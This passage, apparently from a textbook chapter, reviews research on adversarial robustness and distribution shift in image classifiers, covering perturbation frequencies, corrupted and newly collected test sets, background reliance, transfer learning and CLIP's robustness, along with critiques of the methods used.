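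*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared datasets by removing frequencies during training. Dropping 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy on unfiltered test images by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

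### Why fine detail is not always fragile

Non-robust features tend to be high-frequency ones because natural images have most of their contrast at low frequencies. Fine patterns therefore usually vary little from one photograph to the next, and a small perturbation can outweigh that variation, as with the checkerboard pattern in the earlier example. People often assume that non-robust features are high-frequency because both kinds are hard to see.

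But that pattern was fragile because it varied little between photographs, not because of its frequency. A faint difference in brightness between the left and right halves of a picture has a very low frequency, yet a small perturbation could reverse it just as easily if it varied as little. A zebra's stripes in a small picture are fine detail, but their contrast is far too strong for a change of 8/255 to reverse.

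Attacks on real networks confirm that the two properties differ. Maiya and colleagues restricted perturbations to chosen frequencies and measured their effect. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, perturbations worked mainly through low and middle frequencies even in ordinary networks, and adversarial training concentrated them further in that range. The idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise therefore came partly from studying CIFAR-10.

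The frequencies of a perturbation depend on the dataset and also, according to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), on which frequencies the attacked network responds to. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes adversarial examples for networks trained only on low frequencies. These examples must exploit fragile features in the coarse part of the image.

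Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt training images lead to the same conclusion. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compared images made by their method with the pictures the search started from. Images made with a robust network differed from the starting pictures mostly at low frequencies, while those made with an ordinary network differed mostly at middle frequencies, not at the highest ones.

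### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

Non-robust features help a classifier on average, but they could still mislead it on particular photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, without perturbing them. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at a Euclidean budget of 1, and sorted the images by which network was right:

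| Correct networks | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Standard only | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Robust only | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the standard network fails on the 2,140 images because brittle cues, which they call natural jammers, point to the wrong label. This is possible because a useful feature only has to predict the label on average over the data, so it can point to the wrong label in some images. The claim that such cues caused these particular errors needs evidence.

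Two imperfect networks rarely make exactly the same mistakes, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. To show that the 4.28% reflects brittle cues, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare it with the share of images that a second standard ResNet-50 gets right when the original one fails. They did not report this comparison, though they repeated their analysis with 17 robust networks and found shares between 3.1% and 5.3%.

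They then applied a low-pass filter to the images. The standard network now classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly, as one would expect if misleading fine detail had caused the errors. On the 5,002 images that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

The opposite directions of these changes reveal little because they follow from how the groups were defined. The standard network's accuracy starts at 0% in one group and 100% in the other, so any treatment that changes its accuracy must raise the first and lower the second. The size of the recovery is more informative, but borderline images could also produce it. If "cat" has a probability of 40% and the correct label "fox" has 38%, almost any change might reverse their order. The robust network's success suggests that these images are not especially hard, so the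 correct label may often have been a close second. The standard network's average confidence was 52% on this group, compared with 66% on the images that only it got right.

Filtering the 9,787 images that both networks misclassified would show how often the filter corrects errors in general. Those images are probably harder, so a fairer comparison would use images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right. The paper reports neither test. The filter also caused about 4,900 new errors while correcting about 680, because it made the standard network misclassify 14.9% of the images that both networks had classified correctly.

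Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also restored some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues saw this recovery with six methods of resizing, and also when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. Resizing artefacts therefore probably don't explain the recovery, but borderline predictions might.

### Moving the fine detail to another picture

If the misleading detail were a self-contained pattern, it should also mislead the network in another photograph. Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of an image from the robust-only group with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network repeated its wrong label for the first image in only 0.17% of the combined images, averaged over five sets of random pairs. Picking one of the 1,000 labels at random would produce that label 0.1% of the time.

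As a control, Zhang and colleagues split images from the robust-only group into high and low frequencies, then recombined the two parts of each image. The wrong prediction stayed the same in 99.9% of cases, so the processing did not cause the failure to transfer. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when combined with the coarse structure of the same image.

The 0.17% is not directly comparable with the 31.8% recovery after filtering. Recovery requires only that the correct label score higher than the wrong one, which may have been barely ahead. In the transplant, the added detail has to override the correct label of a different picture, one clear enough for both networks to recognise, and also produce one particular wrong label. Even fine detail that normally helps classification might fail that test. Transplanting the high frequencies of correctly classified images would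 show whether the failure is specific to misleading detail.

### Different errors after a small crop

Cropping 2% of the image from the edges changed which photographs belonged to the robust-only group. In a run that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 left the group and 873 others joined it. Crops of up to 8% replaced more of the images, but after every crop the group had between about 2,270 and 2,290 members. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because individual errors are easy to correct but their number hardly changes. They found similar turnover with mild low-pass filtering and on six other datasets.

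A stable total doesn't require a special explanation. The robust-only group minus the standard-only group always equals the difference between the two networks' numbers of correct answers, which was 2,140 − 5,002 = −2,862 before the crop and −2,904 after a 2% crop. If a crop barely changes either network's accuracy or how often exactly one of them is right, both groups must stay about the same size, whatever causes the errors. Many borderline images crossing the decision boundary in both directions would keep the group sizes stable in this way.

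The turnover does show that the label "jammed" describes a network's response to a particular version of a photograph, not a lasting property of the photograph. Changing the networks also changes which photographs are jammed. When Zhang and colleagues kept the standard network and changed only the robust network's training budget, 40% to 47% of the images in each group were also in the other. The overlap between architectures was typically below 15%, so most of the affected images differed. Two random groups of this size would overlap by only about 2%, though, so some photographs are more likely than others to cause such errors.

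## What happens when test images differ from training images

ImageNet's validation photographs come from the same sources as its training images, so cues that predict the label in one set usually predict it in the other. In use, a classifier receives images with new cameras, weather, rooms and drawing styles. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training images and those of later images. Some features still predict the label under every small perturbation but stop predicting it after a distribution shift.

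### Robust features and stable features

Robustness concerns the worst allowed perturbation of images from the original distribution 𝒟. Stability concerns unperturbed images from some other distribution 𝒟′. A feature f that is useful on 𝒟 is stable under the shift if, for some ρ′ clearly above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho'$$

The correlation has to keep its sign, because the trained classifier's weights no longer change. Neither property implies the other, so all four combinations are possible:

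| | Still predicts the label after the shift | Stops predicting the label |
|---|---|---|
| Survives small perturbations | The outline of a cow | The grass behind the cow |
| Small perturbations can reverse it | Faint markings that separate two similar bird species | A faint sensor pattern from the camera that took most of the cow pictures |

Grass fills much of the picture and differs from sand by far more than eight colour steps per value, the usual limit on an attacker's changes, so the attacker cannot erase it. But the grass is gone when a cow stands on a beach. Modas gives the similar example of a fish on a grass field, which a network may label "rabbit". By contrast, an attacker could hide the bird's markings, but the bird has them in any setting.

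A feature's stability depends on the chosen shift, just as its robustness depends on the chosen perturbations. For example, grass remains a good cue if the new photographs come from other green farms.

The adversarial training loss depends on the perturbation budget but not on 𝒟′. It discourages the use of features in the bottom row of the table, including the stable ones, but does not directly discourage the use of grass.

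### Why gains on noise can come with losses on fog

Artificial corruptions are the easiest shift to study because researchers can apply them to existing test images at a chosen strength. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues used it to compare networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. One was trained on images with random noise, another was adversarially trained, and a third was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations selected for high standard accuracy. The researchers removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes both.

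| Test images | Standard training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% | 76.21% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% | 94.63% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% | 86.13% |

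Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Relative to coarse structure, random noise contains much more fine detail than photographs do, and blur mainly removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter coarse structure. Training with noise or adversarial perturbations makes a network rely on coarse structure instead of fine detail. This helps with noise and blur but hurts when fog alters the coarse structure.

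To test this, they added noise confined to chosen frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. The other two did far better with high-frequency noise.

They also placed a low-pass filter in front of a network to force it to depend on coarse structure. Accuracy rose from 56.77% to 87.70% on glass blur and fell from 89.97% to 81.91% on fog, although this network had not trained on noise or adversarial perturbations. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between training methods because the filter changes only how much fine detail reaches the network. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the coarsest structure raised accuracy on fog from 57.15% to 64.59%.

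The adversarially trained network's results on altered images partly reflect its lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Relative to unaltered images, fog lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by 6.3. Contrast changes lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points and the ordinary network's by 14.0, so the table doesn't show that adversarial training made the network more sensitive to contrast. However, Yin and colleagues also cite earlier networks whose accuracy under the most severe contrast change was 85.66% after standard training and 55.29% after adversarial training.

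Whether adversarial training helps on average depends on the measure. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it was 8% worse by another common score, which divides each error rate by the ordinary network's before averaging. That score gives great weight to mild corruptions, where the ordinary network makes few errors. When only the brightness changed, for instance, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%.

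Frequency doesn't fully explain how well a network handles altered images. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", which adds as much energy at each frequency as real fog does, and trained a network on images with this noise. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, where natural images have most of their contrast. Fog noise also doesn't reproduce the way the frequencies in real fog combine into a smooth haze.

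AutoAugment improved on standard training for every corruption except pixelation, so a method can raise accuracy on noise without reducing it on fog. Adversarial training also helped on most of the corrupted medical images that Mouton and colleagues tested, but those corruptions were artificial too.

### Newly collected photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks to find out whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs. Their test sets included ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating the procedure behind the original test set; ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places; and sets of neighbouring video frames.

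Accuracy on new photographs can mislead, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but the shift costs it 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

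$$\mathrm{acc}_{new}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{old}(f)\big)$$

The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. It fits ordinary networks almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and closely on ObjectNet. A method can have positive effective robustness even if it lowers both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change the method makes to a network's accuracy on the new photographs.

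Robustness to artificial image changes predicted little about effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among non-standard networks, the correlation with effective robustness was 0.24 for robustness to corruptions and −0.05 for robustness to adversarial perturbations.

Taori and colleagues tested networks on two sets of video frames, counting a frame as correct only if the network also labelled all its close neighbours correctly. Adversarially trained networks scored on average 6.7 points higher on one set and 4.9 points higher on the other than ordinary networks with equal accuracy on single frames. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this shift resembles the perturbations used in adversarial training. But adversarial training also reduced accuracy on single frames, so adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the two sets than ordinary ResNet-50s.

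The benefit was larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. It also had extra layers that remove noise from its internal maps, so adversarial training may not account for all of this robustness. Renditions often keep an object's shape but change its texture, which may help networks that depend less on fine detail.

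These correlations come from published networks that differ in many ways at once, so they don't show what changing one factor would do. For example, networks that classify blurred images well tend to have higher effective robustness on new photographs, but training a network on blurred images doesn't raise it much.

### How an attacker can make backgrounds attractive

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make a network depend more on backgrounds. Their model predicts a number Y as a sum of features weighted by θ. Core features determine Y, while spurious features only correlate with the core ones in the training data, as grass does with cows.

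For a given input, an attacker with budget ε can increase the size of the error by ε‖θ‖_q. If the budget limits Euclidean length, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights. If it limits the maximum change, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of their absolute values. For normally distributed features and noise, Moayeri and colleagues show that the adversarial loss is

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

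where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. At ε = 0 the loss is just σ². As ε grows, training accepts a larger ordinary error in return for a smaller ‖θ‖_q.

An invented example shows when this favours the background. Suppose the core feature equals Y exactly and the background has a correlation of 0.9 with Y. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's budget is measured in Euclidean distance.

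| Weights on core and background | Squared error, no attack | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.2 | Adversarial loss, ε = 1 | Squared error once background is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If all the weight is on the core feature, an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by ε. If the weight is divided equally between the core feature and the background, the length of the weights is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the attacker can move the prediction by only 0.71ε. But dividing the weight causes a squared error of 0.05, because the background sometimes disagrees with the core feature, so it is worthwhile only when the budget is large. (Shrinking all the weights lowers both losses at ε = 1 without changing their order.) If the background later becomes unrelated to the object, the error of the divided solution becomes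 ten times as large.

A maximum-norm attacker can change each feature by the full ε, so the prediction moves by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε and dividing the weight between the features gives no protection. Dividing the weight helps only if the background varies on a larger scale. If the background's values were three times as large, a weight of 0.17 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.5 does now, and the attacker could move the prediction by only 0.67ε.

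In the model, core and spurious features are separate inputs and data is unlimited. But in a photograph, colour may belong to both the object and its surroundings. The theorem therefore shows only that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, and experiments have to establish whether it does so on real images.

### Robust networks and swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with Euclidean budgets and ten with maximum-norm budgets. They measured accuracy on two sets of ImageNet-9 pictures, with each object pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class in one set and from a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the sets shows how much a misleading background matters.

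Nine of the ten networks with Euclidean budgets lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the backgrounds became random, but only five of the ten with maximum-norm budgets did. A ResNet-50 with a Euclidean budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, all ten networks with Euclidean budgets and six of the ten with maximum-norm budgets had a larger gap than the ordinary networks.

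The evidence is consistent for Euclidean budgets and mixed for maximum-norm ones, much as the model predicts. But in some tests on a wider ResNet, maximum-norm training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain.

These experiments don't show that the divided budget is the reason, because adversarial training also removes fragile cues to the object itself, such as fine patterns in a bird's feathers. A network that recognises the object less well benefits more from using the background, even if the background offers no extra protection against an attacker. The robust ResNet-50 in the example above had a standard accuracy of 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary one. Testing ordinary networks with equally low accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

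The evidence from ObjectNet has a similar problem. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly constant for ordinary corruptions but fell for robust networks on ObjectNet, and they attribute the fall to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds. However, Taori and colleagues' straight line relates the log-odds of accuracy on original and shifted images, which doesn't imply a constant ratio. If a shift lowers the log-odds by 2, a network with 75.8% accuracy falls to 30% and one with 56.1% falls to 15%. The ratio is 0.39 for the first network and 0.26 for the second, although both lost the same amount in log-odds. ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so poor results need not come from backgrounds.

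Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 training pictures by raising one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 colour steps. They made most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They then trained networks in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became a more reliable sign of the group of classes, and it rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images.

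The tint is a robust but unstable feature. It raises robust accuracy while the test images keep it, so spurious cues do not always make a network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. But the tint would indicate the wrong group if the colours were reversed, and measuring robust accuracy on images like those in training cannot detect this problem.

### Learning a new task from a robust network

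A network can also be useful after a shift if someone retrains part of it. In transfer learning, researchers train a network on one task, usually ImageNet classification, and reuse it for another. Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet normally transfer better, so one might expect robust networks, which are less accurate on ImageNet, to transfer worse.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the opposite. They trained the robust networks that Moayeri and colleagues later tested, and reused them on twelve image datasets. In one version they kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its last features, and in the other they retrained all the weights.

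| New images | Fixed features, robust | Fixed features, standard | All weights retrained, robust | All weights retrained, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Bird species | 50.75% | 48.40% | 76.41% | 75.90% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |

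Robust networks have a large advantage over ordinary ones with fixed features on the two CIFAR sets, and a small one or none elsewhere. The gap narrows when all the weights are retrained, presumably because the ordinary network can then learn whatever features it lacked. Salman and colleagues chose the best perturbation budget for each dataset with one set of runs and measured accuracy with another. This rules out a lucky run as the explanation, though the robust networks had one more setting to tune.

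Among six architectures adversarially trained with the same Euclidean perturbation budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66%, and the more accurate networks transferred better to CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy each improve transfer. Adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so the best budget is a compromise between the two.

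That compromise depends on the new task. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other sets. Salman and colleagues suggest that many of those tasks require finer distinctions. Suppose a single pixel of brightness δ perfectly separates two classes. A network trained to ignore changes up to ε will miss that pixel if ε is larger than δ. Such a pixel is both fragile and stable, like the faint markings on the bird.

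To test this, they shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR-10's size, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer. The datasets then responded much more similarly to the budget. This supports the explanation, but shrinking also blurs the images, and robust networks tend to cope well with blur. The large gains on CIFAR may therefore arise partly because the enlarged images lack the fine detail that an ordinary ImageNet network relies on.

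Good transfer is compatible with the findings on backgrounds because the new linear classifier can give little weight to a background feature that doesn't help with the new task. In Waterbirds, backgrounds matched the birds in 95% of the training pictures, so using them helped the retrained last layer classify those pictures. Modas found the invariances of robust networks useful when training data are scarce, such as when judging how full a container is. This is consistent with the idea that these invariances leave a new classifier fewer irrelevant details to fit.

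### Training data and the case of CLIP

Changing the training dataset can affect a network's stability more than adversarial training, which changes how the network learns from a fixed dataset. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, training on larger and more varied collections was the only method that helped across several kinds of new photographs. But the best network trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

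Training on more images was not enough on its own to raise effective robustness. Two networks used the same 300 million extra images, but one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.23. In a controlled experiment, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the images or one eighth of the classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

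The caption-matching model CLIP lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet networks lost about 12. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cow". Its advantage could therefore come from the number of images, their variety, the captions in training, the captions used for classification, or the contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption.

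Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, so the same pictures had both class labels and natural text. They then trained two networks with the same image architecture, one on the text with CLIP's method and the other on the labels.

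Both networks followed the same trend on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came near the original CLIP's effective robustness. Replacing the untrained text component with OpenAI's trained one raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Language therefore brought no measurable benefit under shift when the images were the same. But the text-trained network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit in much more accurate networks.

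In the converse experiment, Fang and colleagues kept a varied collection of pictures but removed nearly all the language. They used almost 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training was known to produce effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on about 1.7 million of them, which they labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

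This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although CLIP learned from full captions and this network learned only from matched class names.

Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred ways of wording the captions used for classification. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses did the same. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures didn't help either. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause by citing Taori and colleagues' experiments with random subsets. This is the weakest step in their argument, because those subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues warned that size might start to matter only in much larger collections.

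Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of CLIP's training images is the main cause of its robustness. Their experiments show that robustness depends far more on the choice of images than on the captions. The experiments didn't isolate the effect of diversity, though, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection also differ in subject matter, selection and labelling. Captions still help indirectly, because they let researchers use varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them.

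### Later tests of the data explanation

Training images that closely resemble the test images cannot explain all of CLIP's robustness advantage. The web pictures used to train CLIP may include images like those in the shifted test sets, and if it was trained on thousands of sketches, a test on sketches is hardly a shift. But *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that CLIP remained strongly robust after other researchers removed training images similar to the test images.

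*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) offers less direct support for the role of data. It describes a finding that a model's accuracy on its own pretraining data also correlates with its accuracy on shifted images. This is again a correlation between models, so it is consistent with the data explanation but doesn't show that the data is the cause.

Controlled comparisons differ on whether training with captions improves robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) held the quantity and diversity of data constant and found that, among accurate models, those trained with captions were less robust than those trained with ordinary labels. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a slight advantage for captions.

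The 2025 experiments come closer to varying diversity alone, because they combine photographs with chosen amounts of clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles. Networks trained with labels on photographs alone scored 32.6% on paintings, 15.0% on sketches and 0.7% on quick line drawings. Adding styles to the training set improved both label-trained networks' and CLIP's results. CLIP's advantage was clearer when the training set included the test style only for classes other than those being tested. When training left out the test style entirely, label-trained networks sometimes matched CLIP. Richer captions may explain the difference.

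Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that extra data brings only small gains. That view is therefore out of date, but they also found that variety in the data helps where size alone does not, and this finding has held up. Fang and colleagues' main conclusion has held up too, although their claim that language contributes little or nothing may be slightly too strong. None of these comparisons included the much larger vision-language models of 2026, whose training mixtures would be far more expensive to vary.

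Even CLIP still responds unlike people to some images, such as the noise that Salvatore and colleagues made it match to captions.
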